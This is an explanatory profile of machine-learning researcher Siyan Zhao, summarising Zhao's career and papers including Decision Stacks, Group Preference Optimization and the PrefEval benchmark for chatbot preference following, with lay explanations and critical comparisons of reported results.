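# Siyan Zhao: research on group preferences, personalisation and diffusion language models

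## Education, research posts and collaborators

Siyan Zhao is a machine-learning researcher who works mainly on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. After "the capital of France is", for example, it gives "Paris" a much higher probability than "cheese". It can write whole pages by repeatedly picking likely words. Much of Zhao's work is about fitting a model's answers to the preferences of a particular group or person. Since 2025 Zhao has mostly worked on training models to reason, including a newer kind of model that can fill in the words of a sentence in any order. In February 2026 Zhao was a fourth-year doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), advised by Aditya Grover. On a personal homepage, Zhao describes the main research interest as "endowing machines with human-like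 reasoning and efficiency".

### Toronto, 2019–2022

Zhao took a bachelor's degree in Engineering Science at the University of Toronto, in the Machine Intelligence programme. Zhao's first research posts were also in Toronto and involved research on cars. According to the *Experience* page of Zhao's website, Zhao was a student researcher at the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research, from May 2019 to September 2022, working on imitation learning and traffic prediction. In imitation learning, a program learns from records of someone else doing the task. A driving program, for instance, trains on hours of logged human driving until it outputs roughly the steering angle that the human chose in the same situation. If the car drifts into a position that isn't in the logs, the program has no example to copy.

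From May 2020 to January 2021, Zhao was also a research intern at NVIDIA's AI lab in Toronto, working on multi-agent reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose outputs that earn a higher numerical reward. A simulated car might earn one point for every junction it clears and lose a hundred for a collision. Over many thousands of simulated trips, the training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, without anyone supplying the correct steering angle. In the multi-agent version, several cars act in the same traffic, so the best move for one depends on what the others do. Zhao also mentions working on 3D perception (locating objects in space from sensor data) before the doctorate.

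### Doctoral work in Grover's group

Zhao gives no starting date for the doctorate, but a fourth-year student in February 2026 would normally have begun in autumn 2022, just as the Vector post ended. Grover is an assistant professor who leads UCLA's Machine Intelligence group (MINT), which Grover says develops "AI systems that can interact and reason with limited supervision". Grover's research combines generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, with sequential decision making, where each action changes the situation for the next, as in driving. Much of the group's applied work is on weather and climate, which do not appear in Zhao's papers. The engineering school's profile, UCLA Samueli's *Aditya Grover*, also lists an interest in learning from unlabelled data and a 2024 AI2050 Early Career Fellowship.

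Zhao's first paper with Grover, *Decision Stacks* (2023), combines those two interests by using generative models to plan actions. Two types of generative model are important to this paper and to most of Zhao's later work. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one item at a time, each conditioned on those before it. To write "the dog chased the cat", it produces "the", then "dog" given "the", then "chased" given "the dog", and so on. A diffusion model starts from a corrupted version of the data and restores it over several steps, which it learns to do by training on examples that its developers deliberately corrupted. Image generators are a familiar example. They start with random specks and remove a little of the noise at each step until a picture is left.

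A diffusion language model starts from masked text rather than the visual noise used for images. Given five blanks, it might fill in "dog" and "cat" first and "chased" a step later. Guo and Tan (2026) note in *Lost in Diffusion* that autoregressive models have dominated text generation in recent years. A growing number of researchers, including Zhao since 2025, are exploring diffusion as an alternative.

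Before that, Zhao turned from planning to language models in *Group Preference Optimization* (2024), with John Dang and Grover. The paper is about matching a model's answers to the views of a particular group from a few examples, and its method takes embeddings as input. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. "The room was spotless" and "our bedroom was very clean" have few words in common, but a good model represents them with similar lists, and represents "the train was late" with a rather different one. Software can therefore compare the meanings of texts by comparing their embeddings.

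A more common way to adapt a language model is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. For example, a hospital could train a general-purpose model on a few thousand radiology reports. This changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so it writes more like a radiologist. *MedMax* (2025), which Zhao co-authored with Hritik Bansal as first author, applied fine-tuning to biomedical assistants that handle both images and text.

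Many of Zhao's co-authors come from Grover's group. The four doctoral students on an undated MINT member list are Tung Nguyen, Bansal, Zhao and Daniel Israel, whom Grover advises jointly with the UCLA computer scientist Guy Van den Broeck. Israel has co-written three papers with Zhao, and Nguyen has co-written two. Bansal, Dang and Devaansh Gupta have co-written one each, Gupta's being the 2025 reasoning paper *d1*. The *Zhao, Siyan* page in the bibliography ML Anthology has twenty entries for ten distinct papers, with workshop versions listed separately. Zhao is first author of seven of the ten, and Grover is a co-author of eight. The other two were written with researchers at the companies where Zhao did internships.

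### Prepacking and the decision-boundary study

Zhao's stated interest in efficiency shows most directly in *Prepacking* (2025), by Zhao, Israel, Van den Broeck and Grover. A language model has to process a prompt before it can write a reply, and servers process many prompts together, usually by padding the short ones with filler to match the longest. A ten-word prompt processed with a thousand-word one therefore takes up a thousand places. *Prepacking* instead puts several short prompts end to end in one row, which removes most of the filler, and adjusts the model's settings so that the prompts do not influence one another. A 2024 workshop paper by the same four people, with Israel as first author, dealt with the later step of writing the output, generating several sequences at once.

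*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, also from 2024 and written by Zhao, Nguyen and Grover, is about how models adapt to a task from examples in the input, without changes to their parameters. If a prompt contains three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and a fourth with no mark, a capable model will usually continue with the right word, although nobody trained it for that task. The study tested this ability, called in-context learning, on simple two-class sorting tasks and mapped the decision boundary, where a model's answer switches from one class to the other. Many standard classifiers would separate dots on a sheet of paper with a straight line or a gentle curve. The language models' boundaries were "irregular and non-smooth", as Zhao wrote in the abstract of a conference talk, so two almost identical inputs can get different labels.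 A few correct answers therefore may not show that a model will label similar inputs correctly, at least on simple tasks like these.

The study won either best paper or runner-up at the Foundation Model Interventions (MINT) workshop, part of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, but it is not clear from the public record which. On the homepage, Zhao reports "the best paper award" in the news entries but "Best Paper Runner-Up" in the list of papers. The organisers promised an iPad for the best paper in the workshop's *call for papers* (2024), but the winner's name is not given there or in the NeurIPS schedule, which lists Zhao as giving one of five spotlight talks on the morning of 15 December and an award ceremony in the late afternoon. The news entry is dated September 2024, before the workshop had finished choosing its papers, so Zhao must have added the line about the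 award later.

(The workshop and Grover's group both use the abbreviation MINT, but they are separate. The workshop's organisers, Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Interventions*, describe its purpose as understanding the inner workings of large general-purpose models and finding ways to intervene in them, partly to reduce harmful output.)

### Amazon and Meta

Zhao was an applied scientist intern at Amazon AGI Labs in Sunnyvale, California, from June to September 2024. The project was a benchmark that tests whether a chatbot still follows a preference the user stated much earlier in a long conversation. It became the *PrefEval* paper, which Zhao wrote with Mingyi Hong, Yang Liu, Devamanyu Hazarika and Kaixiang Lin. The ICLR conference selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. According to Zhao, 1.8% of papers received one.

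Zhao's next internship, at Meta Superintelligence Labs in Menlo Park from June to September 2025, was on a reinforcement learning framework for diffusion language models. In May, Zhao had already given invited talks on *d1*, a paper written with Gupta, Qinqing Zheng and Grover about training such models to reason. Two more papers on the same theme followed, both with Meta researchers. Zhao was first author of *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization*. The other, *SPG*, has Chenyu Wang as first author and dates from October 2025, according to the Meta AI staff profile of co-author DiJia (Andy) Su.

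Feiyu Chen of Meta co-authored both papers and the next one, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), on which Chen and Grover shared the role of adviser. The paper, from January 2026, presents a way for a language model to act as its own teacher. Part of the motivation is a problem familiar from imitation learning for cars. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model trained only on expert solutions gets no practice with its own mistakes, which can compound when the model is used.

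A note under that paper's author list is also the most recent evidence of Zhao's position. According to the note, the work was done at UCLA and during a "part-time internship at Meta". That would mean Zhao spent longer at Meta than the four months listed on the *Experience* page, but no dates are given for the part-time internship. In April 2026, the latest entry on Zhao's *news* page was from September 2025. No dissertation or announcement of a new job had surfaced by December 2026. If Zhao is still enrolled, this would be the fifth year of the doctorate.

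### Fellowship, teaching and public statements

Zhao received the 2024 Amazon Fellowship that August, midway through the Amazon internship. Zhao's website lists one course under "Teaching", UCLA's CS M146, an introduction to machine learning, in autumn 2023, but does not specify Zhao's role. The invited talks are all about *d1*. In May 2025 Zhao spoke at the ASAP seminar, to the natural language processing group at the University of Hong Kong, at the Hao AI Lab of the University of California, San Diego, and at NVIDIA, where Zhao was no longer an intern. Zhao also spoke at Tesla AI in October.

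Zhao's website has papers, talks and awards, but no interview, essay or open letter about the risks of AI or about alignment in the broad sense of keeping powerful systems to human intentions. The subtitle of *Group Preference Optimization* uses "alignment" in the narrower sense of fitting a model's answers to a group's preferences. The closest thing to a general claim about where AI is heading is a line that Zhao and six co-authors placed at the top of the web page for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*: "sufficiently capable systems can refine themselves by reflecting on outcomes". They present it as the idea behind a training method and do not discuss whether such self-refinement would be safe.

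## Decision Stacks and Group Preference Optimization

One of Zhao's first two papers with Grover is about steering a simulated robot, and the other is about predicting how a group of people will answer a survey. Both use a separate model for each part of the job, so researchers can train or replace one model without changing the others.

### Decision Stacks

A program that learns to act from recordings has three kinds of data to model: its observations, rewards and actions. Some earlier systems put all three into one sequence, ordered by time, and trained a single model on it. Zhao and Grover (2023) argued in *Decision Stacks*, a NeurIPS paper, that the three are too different for this approach. For example, a robot's joint positions change smoothly, whereas its reward may stay at zero until the end of a task and then jump to one. They therefore trained three generative models, or modules,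 one for each kind of data.

Given a goal G and a first observation o₀, they split the probability of a whole trip into three factors:

P(o, r, a | o₀, G) ≈ P₁(o | o₀, G) × P₂(r | o, G) × P₃(a | o, r, G)

Here o, r and a are the full sequences of observations, rewards and actions. The observation module predicts the observations given the goal, the reward module predicts the rewards from those observations, and the action module predicts the actions from both. Any order would work in theory, but the order matters when data is limited. On one task, predicting rewards before observations lowered the score from 41.1 to 32.1.

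The three modules can train at the same time. During training, the reward module receives the recorded observations rather than the observation module's predictions, so its training doesn't depend on how accurate those predictions are.

At test time there is no recording of the future, so the modules run one after another. Suppose a ball is ten steps into a maze. The observation module predicts the ball's positions from step 11 to the end, given its path so far and the goal. The reward module then predicts the rewards along that path. Finally, the action module chooses the push for step 10, using the real past and the predicted future. The ball moves, the program records its actual position, and all three modules run again. A version that needs less computation plans once and carries out all the pushes without checking where the ball is.

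Zhao and Grover tested Decision Stacks on Maze2D, a standard set of ball-in-a-maze tasks in which the score rises with the time the ball spends near the goal. With a fixed goal, Decision Stacks averaged 131.5 over three mazes. Two earlier planners that also use diffusion models, Decision Diffuser and Diffuser, averaged 109.8 and 80.2. Most of the lead over Decision Diffuser came from the largest maze (171.6 against 111.8), and in the smallest maze Decision Diffuser was slightly ahead. With randomly placed goals, the averages were 123.4, 111.6 and 70.0, in the same order.

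Decision Stacks' lead nearly disappears when a hand-coded controller replaces the learned action models. With a fixed goal, Decision Stacks and Decision Diffuser both score 121.7, because they use the same observation model, and Diffuser scores 119.5. So all three planned about equally good routes, and Decision Stacks' advantage came from turning a route into actions. Its action module uses the whole path, while Decision Diffuser chooses each action from only the current position and the next one.

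Using the whole path should help most when some information is missing. To test this, Zhao and Grover hid two velocity readings from simulated walking robots, so a program had to work out the missing speeds from earlier positions. Over nine tasks, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, they report an average of 74.3 for Decision Stacks, 15.7% higher than the 64.2 for Diffuser, which they name as the closest rival. The gain may be smaller, because they give Decision Transformer an average of 47.9, but its nine listed scores average 69.0. If those nine scores are right, Decision Transformer was the closest rival and the gain was about 8%. With all the readings available, Decision Stacks averaged 81.1, about level with Decision Diffuser (82.2 as published, 80.3 when Zhao and Grover reran it).

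The separate modules also make it easy to mix designs. From eight trained models, Zhao and Grover assembled 18 different agents for a one-legged hopping robot. The best used diffusion models for observations and actions and an autoregressive model for rewards, but it scored only slightly higher than the all-diffusion agent (58.2 to 56.9). They also reused one observation model in six versions of a maze with different rewards or controls. All of these tests used exact numerical readings as input, and they left camera images to future work.

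### How Group Preference Optimization works

Zhao's next paper dealt with a problem in which there is no single expert to copy. If a survey asks whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for society, atheists and Protestants will give different mixes of answers. A developer could fine-tune a separate copy of a language model for each group, but this takes a lot of data and computing for every new group. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, proposed a method, GPO, that needs only a few sample answers from each new group. The ICLR conference published it in 2024. (GPO has nothing to do with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that appears in Zhao's later papers.)

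The method works as follows:

1. **Embed the answers.** Take each survey question and pair it with each of its possible answers. A language model turns every pair into an embedding, x. Attach to it a number y, the share of the group that chose that answer. If 40% chose "very worried", y is 0.4.
2. **Split the data.** Pick one of the training groups at random and divide its pairs at random into context points and target points. The context points keep their y values. The target points have a 0 in place of theirs. All the answers to one question stay on the same side.
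3. **Predict.** A small, separate transformer (the kind of neural network behind most chatbots) takes in all the points and predicts the missing y values.
4. **Adjust.** Compare the predictions with the real shares, change the small transformer's parameters to reduce the error, and start again with another group and another split. The language model's own parameters never change.

Because the group changes from round to round, the transformer can't succeed by memorising one group's opinions. It has to learn how some answers predict others, for instance that a group worried about climate change is also likely to favour stricter pollution rules. After training, it can use a few answers from a group it wasn't trained on to predict that group's other answers. This is in-context learning, but here the model is trained for it directly.

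The training objective is

L(θ) = E [ Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₘ) ], with i running from m + 1 to n

The group has n points, of which the first m are context, and θ stands for the small transformer's parameters. For each target point, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer share. It adds these up and averages over random groups and splits. Better predictions make L larger. (Zhao and colleagues write that training minimises L, so they presumably mean its negative.)

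GPO adapts the standard transformer to this task in two ways. Transformers normally add a position code to each item because order can change meaning, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The order of a group's survey answers does not matter, so GPO drops the codes, and shuffling the context does not change the prediction. Without the codes, the model could match an x with the wrong y, so GPO joins each pair into a single item.

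The other change is a mask that lets each target point draw on the context but not on the other targets. The formula above treats the targets as independent once the context is known. If the model predicted them one by one, each building on the last, the order of the questions would affect the results. Zhao and colleagues tried modelling the links between targets and saw no noticeable improvement. Together, the two changes raised the alignment score, the paper's main measure, by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with a standard transformer.

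When Zhao and colleagues added an embedding of a group description, such as "lives in the Northeast", to GPO's input, its score fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.02. They suggest that the small transformer, unlike a large language model, lacks the general knowledge needed to use such a description.

### The alignment score and the survey tests

The alignment score measures how close a predicted spread of answers is to the real one. For a question whose answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the score is 1 − W/(N − 1). N is the number of possible answers, excluding refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting needed to turn one spread into the other, counting both how much moves and how far.

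Suppose a group splits (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) over four ordered answers and the prediction is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Correcting the prediction means moving 0.1 from the fourth answer to the first, which is three steps, so W is 0.3. The largest possible distance is three, so dividing by N − 1 = 3 gives 0.1, and the score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The final score is the average over all questions.

A model with no information that predicted 0.25 for every answer would score 0.83 on the same question, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. Small differences near the top of the scale can therefore matter a good deal.

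Zhao and colleagues used two survey datasets. OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, supplied 500 contentious questions and 22 US groups, defined by traits such as income, religion, race and party. GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, draws on international surveys. Zhao and colleagues used 14 of its 138 countries and 2,554 questions. Its answer options often have no natural order, so the score for this dataset is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions of answers without regard to order.

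The embeddings came from two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, with 15 context samples per group for Alpaca and 20 for Llama2. They compared it with seven alternatives:

- guessing every answer equally often;
- the language model with no information about the group;
- the language model with a description of the group in its prompt;
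- the language model with sample answers in its prompt;
- a copy of the language model fine-tuned for each group;
- a separate scoring model trained for each group;
- a language model fine-tuned on many groups to make use of sample answers, which they call in-context finetuning.

GPO did best on both collections. On OpinionQA it scored on average 7.1% higher than the runner-up, in-context finetuning, and on GlobalOpinionQA it scored 8.4% higher than the second-best method. In-context finetuning also took about 4.7 times as long to train, because it updates a large language model and GPO updates only a small transformer. Simply putting sample answers in the prompt made the language models do worse than giving them no information. Llama2-13B-chat on its own did worse than a guess that gives every answer equal probability. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because its safety training pushes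 it towards the least harmful-sounding answer.

GPO was tested on new groups, but its small transformer had trained on other groups' answers to the same questions. In-context finetuning, the runner-up, had the same advantage, so its comparison with GPO is fair. The prompted models and the ones fine-tuned for a single group didn't have it, and GPO's lead over them partly reflects that.

Zhao and colleagues also tried GPO on individuals. From each of 15 OpinionQA surveys they took 100 people and 30 questions, used 40% of each person's answers as context and predicted the rest. A person picks only one answer, so they counted how often the method's top prediction was right. GPO did best across the 15 topics. Two of the alternatives need a separate training run for every person, so they were too slow to test on more than one survey, which was about guns.

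### Predicting answers and aligning a model

The paper's abstract describes GPO as an alignment framework that "steers language models to preferences of individual groups", but the experiments only test how well it predicts a group's answers to multiple-choice questions. The language model supplies embeddings, and the small transformer makes the predictions. The worked examples in the appendix are also pie charts of survey answers. The experiments don't measure whether a chatbot with GPO attached writes replies that the group prefers.

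Zhao and colleagues explain in an appendix how GPO could steer free-text replies. A chatbot would write several replies to the same prompt, GPO would predict which of each pair the group prefers, and the chatbot would send the reply that won the most comparisons. GPO could also serve as a reward model, which scores replies so that reinforcement learning can train the chatbot to write better ones. They report no results for either idea. In their list of limitations, they say future work should test GPO on longer replies.

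Another limitation is that a survey may not represent a whole group. All the questions were also in English, which may distort results for people who mainly speak another language. Fitting a model to a group's preferences could also make the model less helpful or more harmful. According to the ethics statement, GPO can reproduce a group's biased or harmful preferences. Someone could also use it to tailor messages that persuade members of a group to do something unethical. The paper contains no safeguard against either risk.

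In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) raise the further problem that people within a group disagree. They mainly criticise Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies. If some members prefer reply A and others reply B, the two signals conflict and the majority's preference prevails. This objection applies less to GPO, because it predicts the whole spread of answers. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that GPO tries to model that spread but note that it was tested only on multiple-choice questions.

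The objection applies more strongly to the untested plan for free text. In one of their examples, 56% of a country's respondents think the European Union has done a "somewhat good job" on climate change and 8% a "very bad job". A chatbot that always sends the reply with the most wins would only ever give the majority's view. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, trains a model to pick opinions in the same proportions as the group holds them, and then write a reply that expresses the opinion it picked.

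On questions answered by Americans, the distribution of opinions that method produced was a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.068 from the real one, compared with 0.352 for DPO. A baseline "inspired by GPO" scored 0.134, but it fine-tunes the language model itself, which makes it closer to the in-context finetuning that GPO beat than to GPO. The new method also needs a separate model for each group, which GPO avoids. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) adds that such methods generally require knowing which group each person belongs to, and proposes inferring the mix of views from people's choices alone.

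### Extensions and comparisons since 2025

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Tianyu Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) is the most direct extension of GPO. It trains GPO's small transformer by federated learning, in which each group trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them. No group has to share its answers. Srewa and colleagues report an alignment score about 4% higher than with ordinary GPO training, and 46% faster convergence. The speed figure compares 634 rounds with 1,180, but each federated round includes six passes of local training, so it doesn't mean 46% less computation.

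*PluralLLM* still predicts only survey answers. *APPA* (2026), a later paper on federated training, points out that neither PluralLLM nor GPO uses its predictor in a full reinforcement learning loop. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) says that GPO's module allows a language model "to dynamically adapt its responses", but the original GPO experiments did not test this.

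For surveys, GPO needs some of a group's answers before it can predict others, but a newer competitor needs only a description of the group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned language models on 3,229 survey questions because they judged OpinionQA's 500 too few for training. Their models cut the distance between predicted and real answers by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives they tried, and the improvement carried over to new groups and new questions. The study did not test GPO, so it isn't known which predicts better when a few answers are available.

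Four other papers have adapted GPO to a task closer to everyday chatbot use, predicting which of two replies a particular person will prefer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) and *P-GenRM* (2026) both used real users' choices from two datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies of similar quality, built so that only one meets the user's personal criteria. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users and very small language models. The table compares GPO with an ordinary reward model that does not account for individual taste. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

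| Source | Test | GPO (% correct) | Ordinary reward model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 54–58 | 68–71 |
| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 55–56 | 62–64 |
| *P-GenRM* | Chatbot Arena | 58–59 | 67–71 |
| *P-GenRM* | PRISM | 57–59 | 63 |
| Ma and colleagues | Arts; lifestyle; society | 59; 67; 68 | 59; 58; 61 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three sets of simulated users | 50–57 | 49–58 |

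In tests by Ma and colleagues, GPO clearly beat the ordinary model in only two of the three subject areas. They had just one question per user, so they had to modify GPO. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, the ordinary model had much larger training sets. GPO still beat a language model that was told the user's demographic details, by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points on PRISM.

Wang and colleagues suspect that methods like GPO lose detail when they compress a person's history into a short list of numbers. The kind of data probably matters too. Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, so GPO can learn from how other groups answered them, but chatbot users mostly ask their own questions. The 1,338 Chatbot Arena comparisons that Ryan and colleagues used come from 1,170 different prompts, so GPO can seldom learn from someone else's choice on the same prompt.

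## PrefEval: testing whether chatbots follow a stated preference

In PrefEval, the benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) from Zhao's Amazon internship, the user tells the chatbot their preference, whereas GPO has to predict what people prefer from a few of their other answers. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* that most of the 2024 models they tested broke the preference after a few turns of unrelated conversation, although a one-sentence reminder often fixed the problem.

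### One test item

In one item, the user opens the conversation by mentioning a severe peanut allergy. After a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user mentions a trip to Thailand and asks for authentic Thai restaurants. Many Thai dishes contain peanuts, so an ordinary list of popular places could be dangerous.

The unrelated turns, each a message and its reply, come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 300 turns, or about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens. Because the turns come from many different people, the imaginary user probably changes subject more abruptly than one person would.

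Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then grades the reply by answering four separate yes-or-no questions. Does the reply violate the preference? Does it mention a preference? If so, is it the wrong one? Is the reply helpful? The answers separate four types of error:

- **Unaware:** the reply recommends restaurants that specialise in peanut sauces and doesn't mention the allergy.
- **Hallucinated:** the reply refers to a preference the user never stated, such as a vegetarian diet, and violates the real one.
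- **Inconsistent:** the reply mentions the allergy but recommends peanut dishes anyway.
- **Unhelpful:** the reply recommends nothing, perhaps because the chatbot says it has no record of the user's preferences.

A reply passes if it has none of these errors. It can include a risky restaurant if it mentions the allergy and explains how to avoid the danger. It can also pass by luck, if it never mentions the allergy but happens to recommend only safe places. But Chen and Paracha (2026) found in *Leto* that a chatbot with no access to the preferences passed only 1.4% of items.

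To check the grader, Zhao and colleagues compared 300 of its assessments with human judgments. People agreed with its final verdict 92–97% of the time, depending on how the user had expressed the preference. Agreement on the four individual questions ranged from 86% to 98%. The grader, Claude 3 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested, and the published agreement rates don't show whether it graded its own replies more leniently.

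### The data and the two tasks

PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, on 20 topics such as hotels, diet, fashion, cars and pets. Claude 3 Sonnet drafted about 10,000 pairs. Human labellers and language models then removed questions that contradicted the preference, already fitted it or lacked necessary details. Zhao and colleagues also put the questions to five models without the preference, and favoured pairs for which the usual answer would violate the preference. About 3,000 pairs remained, from which the researchers picked roughly 50 per topic by hand.

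This selection is meant to make the test hard. PrefEval scores therefore don't measure how often a chatbot would violate a preference in everyday use, where many questions are unrelated to anything the user said earlier.

Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items in total. In the explicit form, the user states it in one sentence. The other two forms are implicit:

- **Choice-based:** The user asks for a video game and the chatbot suggests four, three of them with pixel art. The user picks the fourth and says the others don't appeal. The chatbot should infer that the user dislikes pixel art, though the user might have had another reason. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences aren't certain.
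- **Persona-driven:** The user talks about something else for four to eight turns and reveals the preference in passing. In one example, a school librarian who is planning a reading event mentions needing gluten-free snacks.

PrefEval also has two tasks. In the main one, the chatbot writes a full answer. In the other, it chooses from four options, only one of which fits the preference. The multiple-choice task needs no grader, but it is also easier. After ten turns of filler, six models scored 42–74% on multiple choice with explicit preferences, where guessing would give 25%, but only 10–17% on written answers. Across models, methods and conversation lengths, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). Multiple choice is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, but it overstates how well they follow preferences in written answers.

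### Results for the 2024 models

Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mistral 8x7B on all 20 topics. About 80% of written answers passed with explicit preferences and almost no filler, but fewer than 30% passed after five turns.

The paper's abstract says that accuracy falls below 10% at ten turns for most models. This is true for implicit preferences, but with explicit ones, only the smaller Llama model averaged below 10%.

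They then tried four ways to improve the answers without retraining the model:

- **Reminder:** a sentence after the question asks the model to take the earlier discussion into account and follow the user's preference. It doesn't repeat the preference.
- **Self-criticism:** the model answers, writes a two-sentence critique of whether it followed the preference, and then revises the answer.
- **Worked examples:** the prompt includes five examples of reasoning from a preference to a suitable answer.
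- **Retrieval:** a separate model compares embeddings to find the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question, and the prompt repeats them.

The table shows the percentage of written answers that passed, with explicit preferences.

| Method | All six models, 10 turns | Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 turns | Claude 3 Sonnet, 70 turns | Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 10–17 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
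| Reminder | 46–99 | 99 | 87 | 55 |
| Self-criticism | 74–93 | 93 | 63 | 22 |
| Worked examples | 46–86 | 79 | 34 | 26 |
| Retrieval | 85–92 | 92 | 78 | 70 |

At ten turns, Claude 3 Sonnet could almost always find the preference when reminded to look for it but rarely used it without a reminder, so forgetting wasn't the main problem. At 300 turns, the reminder worked only about half the time and retrieval did better, so by then finding the preference had become difficult too. In a 100-turn conversation, both Claude 3 models did worse when the preference came near the middle than when it came at the beginning or end.

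The methods changed the type of error as well as the number. Without them, most failures were of the unaware type. With the prompting methods, models more often invented a preference, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer because it couldn't find one.

Zhao and colleagues tested four other models on the restaurant questions only. Without help at ten turns, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 50%. With a reminder, o1-preview scored 98% at both ten and 300 turns, while GPT-4o fell from 98% to 23%. Zhao and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be fair, because o1-preview's extra reasoning takes more computation. With a reminder at ten turns, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45%, compared with 96% for the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

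Unexpectedly, models followed a user's first preference more often when the user also stated preferences on other topics during the conversation. Even a contradictory preference stated earlier usually helped models follow the later one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated mentions of preferences draw more of the model's attention to them.

### Fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 16 of the 20 topics. For training data, they used replies that the model had written with the help of a reminder. They trained it to give such replies without the reminder, and with up to ten turns of filler before the question.

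The fine-tuned model beat retrieval, previously the best method, on the four topics it hadn't trained on. Training with ten turns of filler also helped it in conversations of up to 70 turns, much more than training with less filler did.

The training used only explicit preferences, but it also improved accuracy on implicit ones. With five turns of filler, accuracy on persona-driven preferences rose from 2% to 55% for restaurant questions and from 15% to 74% for hotel questions. Accuracy on choice-based preferences rose less, from 4% to 14% for restaurants and from 11% to 52% for hotels. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to apply preferences unprompted, at least on questions that PrefEval's designers chose because a preference applies.

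### PrefEval since 2025

These scores are out of date, but no written-answer result for a leading 2026 model had turned up by December 2026. The leaderboard in Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark* repository lists ten models, none newer than 2024. Models may have little room left to improve on the multiple-choice task. *PREF* (2025), a method for evaluating personalised text, reached 92–97% on 200 implicit questions with three of the original models.

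Researchers now often use PrefEval to compare memory systems, which store information from earlier conversations and add some of it to the prompt. Chen and Paracha ran the written task in November 2026 with ten turns of filler. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, passed only 3.3% of items with the whole conversation in its prompt. The best of six existing memory systems reached 44.2%, and Chen and Paracha's own system, Leto, reached 60.5%.

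Leto's advantage comes largely from a short profile of the user, which it writes before the user asks a question and includes in every prompt. Most of the other systems search for memories that resemble the question, so they may miss a peanut allergy when the user asks about Thai restaurants. By a rough word-matching test, the model's prompt contained the preference in 84% of cases with Leto and in 12–69% with the other systems. Even when Leto supplied the preference, the model followed it only 64% of the time.

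Plain retrieval scored 13.1% in these tests, compared with 85–92% in the original paper. The original retrieval prompt also told the model to follow any relevant preferences it found, which may explain much of the gap.

Other papers have changed the test. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) used the multiple-choice task with 50 turns of filler. *PGMem* (2026) joined sessions from many PrefEval users into one growing conversation. It tested every preference stated so far after adding each session, so ten sessions produce 55 questions.

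*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests preference following over long histories with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also uses an automatic grader, whose overall scores correlated at 0.88 with human scores. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers changing preferences, for instance after a simulated user falls ill or changes jobs. PrefEval includes contradictory preferences but no such reasons for the change.

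### When a preference should not apply

A more basic criticism is that PrefEval never tests whether a chatbot can ignore a preference when it is irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues say that a good assistant should know when to use what it has learned about a user, but the preference is relevant to every question in their dataset. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score even if it would bring up a user's peanut allergy in a conversation about car insurance.

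*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. A model is given a preference and a question and has to decide whether the preference should determine the answer, only contribute to it or play no part. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep.

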